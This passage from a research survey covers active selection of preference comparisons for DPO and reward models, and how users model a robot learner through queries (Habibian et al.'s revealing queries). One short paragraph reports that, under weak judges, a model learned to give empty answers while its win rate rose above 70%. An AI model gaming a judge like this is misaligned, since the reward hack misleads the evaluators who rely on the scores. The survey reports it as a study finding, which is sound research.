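Melikidze and colleagues compared nine selection methods on the roughly 60,000 prompts of UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. They used the resulting comparisons to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, to train a reward model. The table shows the gain over the starting model for six of the methods, averaged over four benchmarks for DPO and measured on RewardBench 2 for the reward model. They treat differences of at least 0.008 for DPO and 0.02 for the reward model as significant.

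| How the method pairs the answers | Gain from DPO | Gain for the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain outcome (InfoMax) | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two answers that could be the best (double Thompson sampling) | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Likely best against likely worst (DRTS) | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Largest possible gap (DeltaUCB) | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Large model against small model, without labels (DeltaQwen) | 0.137 | 0.100 |

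DPO gave better results with 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB than with 60,000 random ones. The claim that one-sixth of the labels is enough is based on this result. The saving was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 comparisons to match training on the full dataset without active selection.

DeltaQwen produced the largest DPO gain without any labels. It always pairs an answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter version and treats the larger model's answer as the better one. A better score after DPO is therefore weak evidence that the learner has gained more information about anyone's preferences. DeltaQwen also did much worse when the researchers used its comparisons to train a reward model or switched to other optimisation methods.

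Oh and colleagues compared one active rule with random selection in online DPO, using four models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters and 10,000 pairs per setting. The rule first picks the prompts on which the model's own answers have the highest entropy, then the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. The prompts covered harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. The win rate was how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to those of the model before DPO. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of model, task and judge, including all six that used judges from OpenAI's GPT-5 family. With GPT-5 itself as judge, a 7-billion-parameter model won 54.7% of comparisons after random selection and 49.0% after active selection. The active rule also took about 20 times as long per cycle, 181 seconds instead of 9.

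Some of the results from weaker judges are hard to trust. In one run, a model learned to give empty answers, and its win rate still rose above 70%. On harmlessness prompts, the active rule prevented some such failures, and Oh and colleagues suggest it may help stabilise fragile models. But in one instruction-following test, models trained with the active rule lost 9.4 points of general accuracy on average, while those trained with random selection gained 1.1. Each average covers only three runs, so a single failed run could account for differences of this size.

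Guo and colleagues reported more favourable results for selecting prompts. They trained two models on two datasets, using either the half of the prompts with the highest preference variance or a random half. Compared with the random half, the selected half raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic benchmark, by 0.2 to 3.4 percentage points. In a separate test, training on the top 10% of UltraFeedback prompts gave a win rate of 34.3%, against 32.5% for the full dataset. This second result is limited evidence for selection, because a random 10% might also have done well. The method also needs a reward model already trained on other comparisons.

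Zhao and Jun found that active selection helped a reward model learn from Anthropic's dataset of human comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. Averaged over 50 runs, the reward model trained with their greedy rule predicted held-out preferences more accurately than those trained with random selection and four other methods. D-optimal design did well early but levelled off, while a rule that chose the most closely matched pairs started slowly and caught up. The greedy rule's reward model was also better at choosing among eight answers to a new prompt, although some confidence intervals included zero. They tested the algorithm with the guarantee only in a modified form and on 100 synthetic pairs, with budgets of up to 20,000 labels.

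The largest claim comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), in which a Google DeepMind team used fewer than 20,000 labels to match the performance of standard training on 200,000. By extrapolation, the team also expects one million labels to match a billion. Their system updates the language model as labels arrive, models uncertainty about the reward, and adds a small positive nudge to each training signal. The tenfold saving was measured for the whole system against a method that collects all its labels in advance, so it does not show how much comes from choosing better questions.

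### What could explain the disagreement

The two main DPO studies agree more than their titles suggest, since in both, standard ways of selecting uncertain comparisons failed to beat random selection. Melikidze and colleagues got their improvement from rules that favor comparisons with a large gap in quality. Favoring a large gap can't be the whole explanation, because the rule that Oh and colleagues tested also does this in its second step.

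The source of the answers is a more likely cause. Thirty models of very different sizes produce both excellent and terrible answers, so a rule that finds the extremes can choose pairs that differ greatly in quality. Answers from a single model are probably more alike, and a random pair may then be nearly as useful as the best one. Oh and colleagues suggest that the current model's answers already provide a strong training signal. A direct test would apply the same rule to answers from many models and to answers from one.

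The two studies also measure different kinds of uncertainty. The ensemble in *ActiveUltraFeedback* learns from the labels which answers score well and how uncertain those scores are. Oh and colleagues use entropy, which measures how unsure the language model is about what to write. A prompt for a short poem may have thousands of equally acceptable answers, and therefore high entropy, even if the learner already knows what the user likes.

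The purpose of the labels matters too. A comparison between two closely matched responses can reveal more about what people want, but one with a clear winner can be a better training example, even if the learner could have predicted the label. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, try to connect the two aims by asking about the reward differences most relevant to improving the language model. Their support for this is a mathematical bound in a simplified setting. But purpose does not fully explain the results, since DeltaUCB also produced the best reward model in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. The learner there could choose among 435 possible pairs for each prompt, whereas the learner in Zhao and Jun's study had a single stored pair.

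The evidence supports active selection when the candidate answers vary widely in quality and labels are expensive. Random selection is the better default when a cheap automatic judge compares a small model's own answers.

### Who supplied the labels

None of the four studies with detailed results collected live answers from people.

| Experiment | Source of the labels |
|---|---|
| Melikidze and colleagues, all tests | A language model scoring each answer |
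| Oh and colleagues, all tests | Reward models and GPT-5 judges |
| Guo and colleagues, selected half | A reward model |
| Guo and colleagues, selected tenth | Stored UltraFeedback labels |
| Zhao and Jun, Anthropic data | Stored human labels |
| Zhao and Jun, synthetic pairs | A simulated annotator |

Guo and colleagues describe the UltraFeedback labels as human annotations, but Melikidze and colleagues class the dataset as synthetic, with a judge model scoring the answers. The 2024 paper that introduced the dataset has "scaled AI feedback" in its title. Asghari and colleagues mention only "choice data" in their abstract, without saying who made the choices.

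Developers also rely on automatic labels outside experiments. According to Melikidze and colleagues, datasets of this kind helped train the open models Zephyr, Tulu 3 and Olmo 2, while Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 used the large-against-small method, which needs no judge. These examples do not show how much the big commercial developers still rely on human comparisons, and the experiments do not show what human annotators are told about the system they are helping to train.

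A study can detect the effect of the user's model of the learner only if people answer the learner's questions live. Stored human labels may reflect what annotators believed at the time, but they do not change with what the new learner asks or appears to know. The GPT-5 judges used by Oh and colleagues were not in a user's position either, because their prompts contained a user's request, two answers and a list of criteria but did not mention a model that would learn from the verdict.

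## What the user's model of the learner is

The *user's model of the learner* is the user's idea of the learner's current belief about the reward function and of the rule by which an answer changes that belief. A user can be right about one and wrong about the other.

### Three beliefs

*ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2026) distinguishes three beliefs that are easy to confuse. The table applies them to the dish robot, where hypothesis 1 gives more weight to stacking and hypothesis 2 to low carrying.

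| Belief | Who holds it | What it is about | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| $b$ | The learner | The user's reward function | Each hypothesis has a probability of 50% |
| $h$ | The user | The learner's belief $b$ | The robot is nearly certain of hypothesis 2 |
| $\hat h$ | The learner | The user's model $h$ | The user thinks the robot is undecided |

The updates and selection rules in the earlier sections use only $b$. The gap between $b$ and $h$ is *teacher-model drift*. In the table, the user overestimates the robot and might leave out something it still needs to learn. A user who underestimates the robot might go over things it has already learned. The robot's estimate $\hat h$ is also wrong, so the robot would not detect the drift.

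The learner can't observe $h$ and has to reconstruct it. In Mirenzi and Admoni's system, where users choose the comparisons themselves, the learner builds $\hat h$ from the comparisons each user has made and the messages it has sent that user. In their simulations, $\hat h$ matches $h$ exactly because the simulated user updates in the way the learner expects, but with real people the match is only an assumption.

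Mirenzi and Admoni represent $h$ as a single belief, as if the user were sure what the learner believed. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, allow for doubt by modeling the user as having a probability distribution over summaries of the learner's belief. A summary gives each feature's average and standard deviation across the trajectories the robot would choose if it had to act now. In their example, also a robot that puts away dishes, an average height of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3 means that the robot would carry the dishes at a middling height but is unsure about this. Such a summary is probably closer to how people think about a robot than a set of probabilities over weights.

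Even a user who understands the update rule can be wrong about $b$. *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (2019) models a teacher who knows exactly how the robot learns from each example, but not its initial belief or which features it uses. The teacher guesses both and revises these guesses as the robot gives feedback. Two teachers who see the same feedback can therefore reach different conclusions about what the robot has learned.

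### Four mistakes behind the same answer

Suppose the user cares most about keeping the dishes low but answers A, the trajectory that stacks them and carries them high. This could be an ordinary slip or the result of any of four mistakes.

The user may be wrong about what the learner knows, as in the earlier example of someone who thinks the robot has already learned to carry the dishes low.

The user may instead be wrong about how the learner updates. They know the robot is undecided, but expect it to interpret answer A as a request to stack the dishes as well. The response model instead treats the answer as evidence that stacking matters more than low carrying. *Second-order Theory of Mind for Human Teachers and Robot Learners* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2025) describes a similar mistake in a card-sorting game. The teacher might think the robot must see every red card go into a pile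 before it learns that red cards belong there, and so waste time on cards it doesn't need. Users can sometimes correct this kind of mistake themselves. *Intuitiveness in Active Teaching* (2020) describes teachers who don't know the robot's algorithm but work out which examples are useful by watching how the robot responds to them.

Third, the user may be wrong about what the robot can do. If they think it never drops anything, they may see no reason for it to carry the dishes low. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. Someone who expects the trained car to drive perfectly may prefer the cliff road, with disastrous results if the car makes mistakes.

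Finally, the user may be wrong about how the world works, for example by thinking the plates are plastic when they are china. They may also misjudge what happened in front of them. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) deals with evaluators who give feedback on what they believe an AI system did, which may differ from what it actually did.

The learner can't tell these four cases apart, so it updates its belief the same way in all of them. But mistakes about the robot's abilities or the world change which option the user prefers, so even a sincere answer is misleading. Mistakes about what the learner knows or how it updates don't change the preference, and they can distort the answer only if the user chooses it for its effect on the learner. Telling the user exactly what the robot believes and how it learns would correct this second kind of mistake, but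 not a mistake about the world, such as thinking the plates are plastic.

A user who misjudges how one answer changes the learner's beliefs will be wrong about what the learner believes by the next query. Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026), in *What Do You Think I Think?*, distinguish this error from misreading the learner's own statements. For example, a teacher who expects every statement to be about the correct rule may misunderstand one about a rival rule.

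### When the learner is wrong about the user

The learner can make the reverse error by assuming that users already know their own reward function. The standard response model allows for mistakes but treats them as random deviations from a fixed preference. Someone who has never thought about how high a robot should carry plates may not have such a preference yet. They may choose high carrying at first, then change their answer after a plate breaks.

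*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) shows how this assumption can fail. In its model, a user repeatedly asks for one of several options without knowing how good each one is. The robot sees the request and chooses which option to carry out. The user then experiences the result, but the robot never learns how much the user liked it.

A simple robot could always carry out the user's most frequent request. If the user knows which option is best and asks for it more often than any other, the expected total loss from the robot's mistakes stays finite. But if the user is still learning and always asks for whatever has worked best so far, the two can settle permanently on a worse option. This can happen when the user has a bad first experience with the better option and stops asking for it, and the robot treats the repeated requests for the worse one as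 evidence of a preference. A robot can provably avoid this by occasionally trying every option, less and less often over time, as long as the user most often asks for the option with the best average result so far.

In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) asked 25 participants to imagine shopping for a sweater with an AI agent. Participants answered questions about ten features, such as price and neckline, and could ask for examples or a technical explanation if they were unsure. All of them asked for help with at least one feature. They could then state a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and 75% after an explanation. Offering help may have encouraged people to ask for it, and the purchase was imaginary. Even so, the results suggest that asking a question is often not enough to find out what someone wants.

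The researchers then built a benchmark with simulated shoppers who form preferences in this way. One language model found the right item 94.3% of the time when it had the shopper's full preferences at the start. After five turns of conversation, the model and the shopper together chose the right item only 27.6% of the time.

Some recent theory still assumes that people know what they want. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), a human acts on a private preference that the assistant has to infer. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) makes the weaker assumption that people's choices get closer to the best ones as they gain experience. Whether users know what they want is a separate issue from their model of the learner. They may still be discovering their preferences without realizing that the robot is learning, and they may be wrong about what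 the robot knows even if their preferences are firm.

### Five levels of reasoning

*The Role of Higher-Order Cognitive Models in Active Learning* (Keurulainen, Alcan and Kyrki, 2024) arranges the possible interactions between user and learner into five levels. Odd levels describe users and even levels describe learners, each of whom reasons about the one at the level below. In the formulas, $Q$ is the query, $q$ is the answer, $w$ is a set of weights, and $h(b)$ is the probability the user assigns to the learner having belief $b$.

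**Level 1: literal answers.** The user reports a preference and ignores what the learner may know:

$$P_1(q \mid Q, w, h) = P(q \mid Q, w).$$

The right-hand side is the ordinary response model. It does not contain $h$, so changing the user's model of the learner has no effect on the answer.

**Level 2: questions that seek information.** The learner assumes that answers are literal, updates its belief by Bayes' theorem and prefers queries that it expects to be useful. If usefulness means expected information gain $I$, the probability of asking query $Q$ is

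$$P_2(Q \mid b) \propto e^{\beta I(Q;\,b)}.$$

The larger $\beta$ is, the more reliably the learner picks the best query. The selection rules described so far all belong to this level.

**Level 3: inference and strategic answers.** The user works backwards from the question to the belief that would have led the learner to ask it:

$$h(b \mid Q) = \frac{P_2(Q \mid b)\,h(b)}{\sum_{b'} P_2(Q \mid b')\,h(b')}.$$

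The user then favours the answer that they expect to give the true weights $w^*$ the highest probability in the learner's updated belief:

$$P_3(q \mid Q, w^*, h) \propto \exp\Bigl(\gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{b \sim h}\bigl[\,b(w^* \mid Q, q)\,\bigr]\Bigr).$$

Here $\gamma$ measures how consistently the user picks the most effective answer, and the average is over what the user currently thinks the learner believes.

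Adding a third hypothesis to the dish example shows how this can reverse an answer. With only two hypotheses, the answer that fits the true weights better always raises their probability, whatever the learner believed before. Suppose hypothesis 2 is true, so stacking has weight 1 and low carrying has weight 3. Under the new hypothesis 3, stacking has weight 0 and low carrying has weight 4. The user thinks the robot has ruled out hypothesis 1, considers the other two equally likely, and so only needs to learn whether stacking matters at all.

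The user expects an answer of A to raise the robot's probability for hypothesis 2 to 87%, because someone who did not care about stacking would almost never choose A. They expect an answer of B to lower it to 47%. With $\gamma = 10$, the user answers A 98% of the time, whereas a literal user with the same weights would do so only 12% of the time. If the user instead thought the robot was evenly divided between hypotheses 1 and 2, they would almost always answer B, even with the same weights and query. An answer meant to help the robot will therefore mislead it if the user's model of the robot is wrong.

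A strategic answer can also influence what the learner asks next. *Machine Teaching of Active Sequential Learners* (Peltola, Çelikok and colleagues, 2018) describes a learner that searches for good options by asking about one at a time. In one example, the learner asks about a poor option. A literal user would probably say no, but the best strategic answer is yes, because it makes the learner more likely to ask next about options near the best one.

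**Level 4: questions that convey information.** The learner takes into account that the user draws conclusions from its questions. It can therefore choose a query that helps the user work out its actual belief $b^*$. The score of such a query is

$$U_4(Q) = h(b^* \mid Q),$$

the probability that the user would give to $b^*$ after seeing the query. A designer can combine this score with information gain, so that a query both collects information and conveys it. A dish robot that has settled the question of stacking could show two trajectories that both stack the dishes but carry them at different heights. A level-4 learner can also interpret the user's answers as strategic.

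**Level 5: reading the intention behind a question.** The user considers whether the learner is asking in order to find something out or to convey something. Keurulainen and colleagues express this as a ratio, called a Bayes factor:

$$BF = \frac{\sum_b P_2(Q \mid b)\,h(b)}{\sum_b P_4(Q \mid b)\,h(b)}.$$

Here $P_4(Q \mid b)$ is the probability that a level-4 learner with belief $b$ would ask the query. A ratio above one suggests that the question is a genuine request for information, and a ratio below one suggests that it is rhetorical. A level-2 dish robot would seldom ask the user to compare a trajectory that has both good features with one that has neither, because the answer is obvious. If it would ask this question 1% of the time and a level-4 robot would ask it 20% of the time, the Bayes factor is 0.05.

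Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, use a related scheme for demonstrations. Their *literal* human performs the task well, while their *pedagogic* human chooses behaviour that will teach a robot the goal. For example, if a robot doesn't know whether walking on grass is allowed, and it is, a literal human is equally likely to use the grass or the pavement, but a pedagogic human always uses the grass. The robot in their experiments starts by treating all possible goals as equally likely, so the mismatches they study concern how the robot interprets behaviour, not what it already knows.

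Level 3 is demanding for a person because the full calculation involves imagining many beliefs the robot might hold, working out which questions each would produce, and predicting how each would change after either answer. People might manage a rough version, or only part of it. Someone could infer what the robot knows and still answer literally, or answer strategically based on a guess they made before the first question.

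### A simulated car buyer

Keurulainen and colleagues illustrate level 3 with a car-shopping website that estimates a customer's ideal price. Some visitors want cheap used cars and others want luxury cars, so the website's belief about the price has two peaks. It shows two cars at a time, choosing pairs with high expected information gain, and the customer picks the better one. The customer is a computer program, and no people took part in any of the experiments.

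The simulated customer sees a series of queries and looks for the belief that best explains them. Since it assumes that the website asks informative questions, it chooses the belief that maximises the total information gain of the observed queries:

$$\hat b = \arg\max_b \sum_{i=1}^{N} I(Q_i;\, b).$$

In the first experiment, the peaks were at −3 and 3 on a normalised price scale, and the website assigned a 90% probability to the group around −3. Most of its uncertainty was therefore about the exact price within that group. After five queries, the customer's estimate of the website's belief was good enough to predict which other pairs would be informative to the website.

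In the second experiment, the researchers made the website's belief about the customer's group much less certain, with probabilities of 60% and 40%, and narrowed both peaks. The website's queries now had to separate the groups as well as find the price within each. This made its belief harder to infer, so the researchers gave the customer 20 queries. The customer did not recover the belief exactly, but found both peaks and detected the uncertainty about the group.

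The third experiment tested whether this inference would change how the customer taught the website. The customer's ideal price was 2, in the group that the website had assigned a low probability. After five queries that reflected the website's mistaken belief, the customer chose a pair of cars to compare and gave the answer. A customer that had ignored the queries and assumed that the website had no particular belief chose two cars near its ideal price. The customer that had learned from the queries chose one car near its ideal price and one near the peak of the website's mistaken belief, which contrasted that belief with the customer's actual preference.

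The simulation shows that queries can contain enough information for a user to infer a learner's belief, at least under favourable conditions, with only one feature and a customer who knew how the website chose its questions and interpreted answers. The results are individual examples, not averages over many runs. The researchers think the corrective comparison would teach the website more efficiently, but they did not measure this. The third experiment let the customer choose the pair, so it does not show that someone could correct the website just by answering its questions.

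Keurulainen and colleagues suggest studies with people as the next step. They cite a 2020 experiment by Colella and colleagues in which people strategically steered a system searching for the best option. But the participants could see everything relevant about the system's internal state, so they did not have to infer it from the questions.

### When the user's model matters

If users answer literally, their model of the learner can't change any answer, which follows directly from the formula for level 1. This helps to explain Mirenzi and Admoni's claim that a learner which chooses its own queries "cannot suffer teacher-model drift". Such a learner scores queries against its own belief, so a user's mistaken idea of that belief does not affect the scores. But the claim holds only if answers are literal, because a level-3 user could still give a misleading answer to a well-chosen query, and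 that answer would influence every later query.

The user's model of the learner can matter in four ways. It can affect how users read a question. For example, a user may decide that a pair of trajectories is about carrying height and ignore the stacking. Merker and colleagues produce this effect deliberately with their explanations, and adjust the response model to match. A user who reads a question this way without being told to will give the same kind of answer, but the standard response model treats it as a judgement on all the features.

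It can also affect what users choose to convey. In the example with three hypotheses, the user teaches the robot about stacking instead of reporting a preference.

Users who pick their own examples rely on their model of the learner even more directly. Mirenzi and Admoni's simulated teacher chooses the comparison that would eliminate the most of the belief it attributes to the learner. If another person has taught the robot in the meantime, that comparison may cover something the robot has already learned. Some evidence suggests that people consider a learner's beliefs when they choose examples. In *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*, participants made necklaces to teach short patterns. A model that accounted for the learner's beliefs predicted their choices better than one that only favoured simple examples, though participants' examples were simpler than the first model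 predicted.

Finally, the user's model of the learner can determine when the user stops answering. A user who overestimates the learner may give it too few answers, even if every answer is literal. In the card-sorting study by Callaghan and colleagues, teachers ended a session when they thought the learner knew the rule, and the session resumed if they were wrong. A household robot has no such check, because only the user can tell it whether it has understood what they want.

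## What people infer from the questions they are asked

A robot's questions can give users clues about whether it has understood them, but Habibian and colleagues argue that these clues can mislead. In their example, a robot is learning to put away dishes. It has learned from earlier answers that the user wants the dishes stacked, but it doesn't know how high to carry them. It shows the user one trajectory that stays close to the table and stacks the dishes, and another that stays high and never stacks them. The robot needs an answer about height, but the user sees that the trajectories differ in both height and stacking, and concludes that the robot is unsure about both.

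The researchers turned this idea into a mathematical model of the user and designed a selection rule around that model. They tested the results in two online surveys, in simulation, and in two studies with a physical robot.

### A model of what the user infers

The model starts with the summary of the learner's belief by feature averages and spreads. In symbols, the true summary is

$$z^* = (\mu, \sigma), \qquad \mu = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim b}\bigl[\Phi(\xi_w)\bigr], \qquad \sigma^2 = \mathrm{Var}_{w \sim b}\bigl[\Phi(\xi_w)\bigr].$$

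Here $\xi_w$ is the best trajectory for weights $w$. In the dish example, height has an average of 0.5 and a spread of 0.3, while the distance of the dishes from the stack has an average and spread of 0, because the robot would always stack them. The summary covers only what the robot would do, so if two very different sets of weights lead to the same behaviour, the spread is zero even though the robot can't tell which set is right.

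The user cannot see $z^*$ and has to infer it from the queries. The model assumes that people expect a query to resemble the behaviour the robot has learned. If $\mu_Q$ and $\sigma_Q$ are the average and spread of the features across the trajectories in query $Q$, then

$$P(Q \mid z) \propto \exp\bigl(-\lVert (\mu_Q, \sigma_Q) - z \rVert^2\bigr).$$

A user may therefore infer that the robot is unsure about the features that differ between the two trajectories and has settled the ones that stay the same.

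An invented calculation shows how this works. Suppose the user considers two possibilities. Either the robot knows to stack and is unsure only about height, as in the summary above, or it is unsure about both features, with an average of 0.5 and a spread of 0.3 for each. Suppose also that the robot has only two queries to choose from. The model then gives these probabilities:

| Query | If the robot knows to stack | If the robot is unsure about both |
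|---|---|---|
| One trajectory low and stacked, the other high and unstacked | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Both trajectories stacked, at heights of 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.44 |

A single query of either kind is weak evidence. A user who starts out undecided and sees the first query will assign a 61% probability to the robot being unsure about both features, rising to 78% after three such queries. Three queries of the second kind would instead lead the user to assign a 75% probability to the truth.

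The last part of the model is memory. Habibian and colleagues assume that people consider only the last $k$ queries, and that they treat the robot's knowledge as constant over that period. If $h(z)$ is the probability that the user gives to summary $z$, then after query $Q_i$

$$h(z) \propto P(z) \prod_{\tau = i-k+1}^{i} P(Q_\tau \mid z),$$

where $P(z)$ is what the user believed about the robot beforehand. This *bounded-memory* assumption simplifies the calculation, but it also removes the user's own answers from the formula. Someone who has just answered three questions about height will presumably expect the robot to have learned something about height. The user in this model draws no such conclusion.

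The user in this model also expects the robot's queries to show roughly what it would do if it had to act, whereas the simulated car buyer of Keurulainen and colleagues expected informative questions. The misunderstanding depends partly on this mistaken idea of how the robot chooses its queries. Someone who knew that the robot was looking for information, and that it could not carry the dishes high and still stack them, might not be misled by the first query.

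### Adding a second aim to the selection rule

A purely *revealing* robot picks the query that gives the user the highest probability of believing the true summary, $h(z^* \mid Q)$. A purely *informative* robot maximises expected information gain $I(Q)$. Habibian and colleagues combine the two aims in one score:

$$Q^* = \arg\max_Q \; \bigl[\, I(Q) + \lambda\, h(z^* \mid Q) \,\bigr].$$

The designer sets $\lambda$. At zero, the robot considers only what it will learn from the answer, and at very large values it considers only what the user will learn from the question. The researchers recommend starting with $\lambda = 1$ and assuming that users remember at least three queries. In the dish example, a robot that considers both shows one trajectory that stays low and stacks the dishes, and another that starts high and then comes down to stack them. The heights differ enough for the answer to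 be useful, and both trajectories show the user that the robot has learned about stacking.

The combined robot asks more revealing questions as it learns. When it knows little, a good query has a high information gain, so the first term can dominate. As answers accumulate, further queries provide less information and the first term shrinks towards zero. The second term does not shrink, because the user can still be wrong about what a robot has learned when the robot is certain. The researchers prove that the queries eventually become purely revealing, assuming that the user's preferences never change and that the user always picks the option with the higher reward. A robot with no remaining uncertainty uses its queries to demonstrate what it has learned, which gives the user a chance to notice if the robot is wrong.

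It also explains why a purely revealing robot learns slowly. Once the spread is close to zero, the most revealing query compares two near-copies of the behaviour the robot already favours, so the user's choice between them provides almost no information.

While the robot is uncertain, the two aims conflict less than the dish example suggests. Suppose the robot knows that stacking has weight 3 and gives equal probability to weights of 3 and −3 for low carrying. Under the logistic response model, the misleading query has an information gain of 0.30 bits, because the user might choose the first trajectory just for its stacking. A query comparing two trajectories that both stack the dishes, one carrying them low and the other high, would provide 0.72 bits. Choosing queries by information gain therefore favours those that hold known features constant where possible.

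The conflict arises when the robot can't vary height fully without giving up the stack. If the combined robot's second trajectory is high for only half the journey, its query provides 0.31 bits, about the same as the misleading query. But if stacking has a weight of only 1, the misleading query provides 0.66 bits and the combined robot's query still provides 0.31. Informative queries are therefore most likely to mislead about features that the robot is already sure about and the user cares about only a little.

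### The online surveys

The first test was a survey of 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who watched videos of a robot arm moving across a table. The robot was learning three preferences: how high to hold its hand, how far to stay from a ball, and whether to finish above a bowl. Each participant saw six sets of three queries. In half the sets the robot was unsure only about height, and in the other half it was unsure about height and the ball. The researchers did not tell participants which, and asked them to rate the robot's knowledge of each preference from 1 (completely unsure) to 5 (fully understood).

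| What the robot was unsure about | Rating for height | Rating for ball | Rating for bowl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height only | 2.71 | 4.67 | 4.15 |
| Height and ball | 2.22 | 2.17 | 3.57 |

In both cases, after only three questions, participants rated the robot as less sure of the preferences it had not learned (p < 0.001 for each comparison). This is good evidence that people can draw roughly correct conclusions about a learner from its questions alone.

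Participants' conclusions were less accurate than the ranking suggests. When the robot was unsure only about height, the average rating for height was just below the midpoint of the scale. The rating for the bowl was 0.58 points lower when the robot was also unsure about the ball, even though it was confident about the bowl in both cases. Participants may have taken the robot's doubt about one feature as a sign of doubt about others.

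The survey used only revealing queries, which the robot had selected with the researchers' model of the user. The researchers reasoned that if people could not interpret these queries, they would hardly do better with more ambiguous ones. The survey is therefore a reasonable first test, but it doesn't show whether ordinary informative queries mislead anyone. It also doesn't show that people reason the way the formula describes, because many simpler rules, such as "whatever changes is what the robot doesn't know", would predict the same ratings.

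A follow-up survey of another 50 participants examined whether people take in a whole query or concentrate on one part of it. Participants saw a robot that was unsure about height and the ball. One version varied both in the same query (*all at once*), and the other varied one feature per query (*one at a time*).

| Version | Rating for height | Rating for ball | Rating for bowl |
|---|---|---|---|
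| All at once | 2.48 | 2.18 | 3.38 |
| One at a time | 2.22 | 2.34 | 3.66 |

The difference between the versions was not significant (p = 0.66), and Habibian and colleagues concluded that people understood both equally well. However, the test compared the overall level of the ratings, which could stay the same even if participants understood the robot better in one version, because they would rate height and the ball lower and the bowl higher. The gap between the bowl and the average of the other two preferences was 1.05 points in the all-at-once version and 1.38 in the one-at-a-time version. The survey doesn't establish whether that difference is real. The researchers expect the all-at-once version to work less well when there are more than three preferences to convey.

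### The simulated users

The simulations compared four ways of choosing queries: at random, by information gain, by the revealing score, and by the combined score with $\lambda = 1$. In each of two environments, the robot arm and a driving task, 100 simulated users with randomly chosen preferences answered 20 queries. They could also answer "I don't know", and were more likely to do so when the two options had similar rewards. The table gives the results for the robot arm after the last query. The user's error is the difference between what the robot had learned and what the user thought it had learned.

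| How the robot chose its queries | User's error about the robot | Robot's regret | Share of "I don't know" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Informative | 0.73 | below 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Revealing | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Combined | 0.39 | below 0.01 | 0.33 |

Simulated users did not learn significantly more about the robot from purely informative queries than from random ones (p = 0.195). When the robot chose queries by the combined score, users understood it about as well as with purely revealing queries, and it learned about as well as with purely informative ones. Habibian and colleagues describe the combined queries as slightly easier to answer than the informative ones, but by the twentieth query there was no significant difference, and the robot using the combined score received slightly more "I don't know" answers.

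The revealing queries were almost certain to succeed because the simulated users interpreted queries with the same formula that the robot used to choose them, which gave the robot a perfect model of its users. The result for informative queries also depends on that formula, because it made users expect the robot to show its learned behaviour, and informative queries often show options far from that behaviour. A user who expected informative questions, like the simulated car buyer, might learn more from them. The finding that informative queries reveal no more than random ones therefore applies to users who expect to see learned behaviour, and studies with people are needed to show how common such users are.

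Further simulations varied $\lambda$, the weight on revealing. Raising it from 1 to 10 reduced the user's average error from 0.390 to 0.328 but increased the robot's regret from 0.001 to 0.008. At $\lambda = 100$, regret reached 0.020, the same level as with random queries, and the user's understanding did not improve further.

Remembering more queries helped users only up to a point. Users who remembered only the latest query did not improve their picture of the robot. The average error fell to 0.358 for users who remembered three queries and to 0.258 for those who remembered ten, but it was 0.300 for those who remembered all 20. A likely reason is that the earliest queries reflected what the robot knew at the start, while the model treats them as evidence about what the robot knows now.

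### Two studies with a physical robot

In the first in-person study, ten people taught a robot arm with seven joints three tasks, which were stacking dishes, marking a target on a table and sorting objects onto shelves. Participants did each task twice, once with the informative robot and once with the combined one, without knowing which was which. In each session, the robot asked eight queries from a list of 100 to 200 and then performed the behaviour it had learned. Participants rated the sessions on a seven-point scale.

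| What participants rated | Informative robot | Combined robot | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of answering | 4.12 | 5.40 | < 0.01 |
| How much the questions revealed | 3.12 | 5.22 | < 0.01 |
| Focus on specific parts of the task | 3.72 | 4.97 | < 0.01 |
| Match between learned behaviour and preferences | 5.47 | 5.92 | 0.233 |

The largest difference was in how much participants thought the questions revealed. The researchers also measured how far each query was from the behaviour the robot finally learned. With the combined robot, this distance shrank over the session, as their proof predicts. A fifth scale measured whether participants thought the robot improved, and included the statement "The robot kept asking things I thought it already knew." This statement is the closest to a measure of a mistaken model of the learner, but the answers to the scale's two items were too inconsistent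 for the researchers to analyse.

The p-values are probably too small, because the analysis appears to have counted several ratings from the same person as independent evidence. The tests have 78 degrees of freedom, but a comparison of ten people's average ratings under two conditions has only nine. A gap of two points on a seven-point scale may well remain significant under a stricter test, but the smaller gaps are less likely to. The last row is also only weak evidence that both robots learned equally well. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference, and a rating of one demonstration is a rough measure of what a robot has learned.

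The informative robot may also have been more confusing than it needed to be. The researchers produced the candidate queries by adding random variations to a starting trajectory and pairing the results at random. Few such pairs will differ in only one feature. With a larger or better-designed list of queries, the robot might have found ones that were both clearer and more useful.

The second study tested whether understanding the robot better has practical benefits. Ten new participants taught both robots two modified tasks. In the sorting task, the robot had to learn which cup to pick up, which shelf to put it on, and whether to put it at the front or the back. The researchers secretly prevented the robot from learning the cup preference, whatever the participant answered. After 12 queries, participants rated how well the robot had learned each preference.

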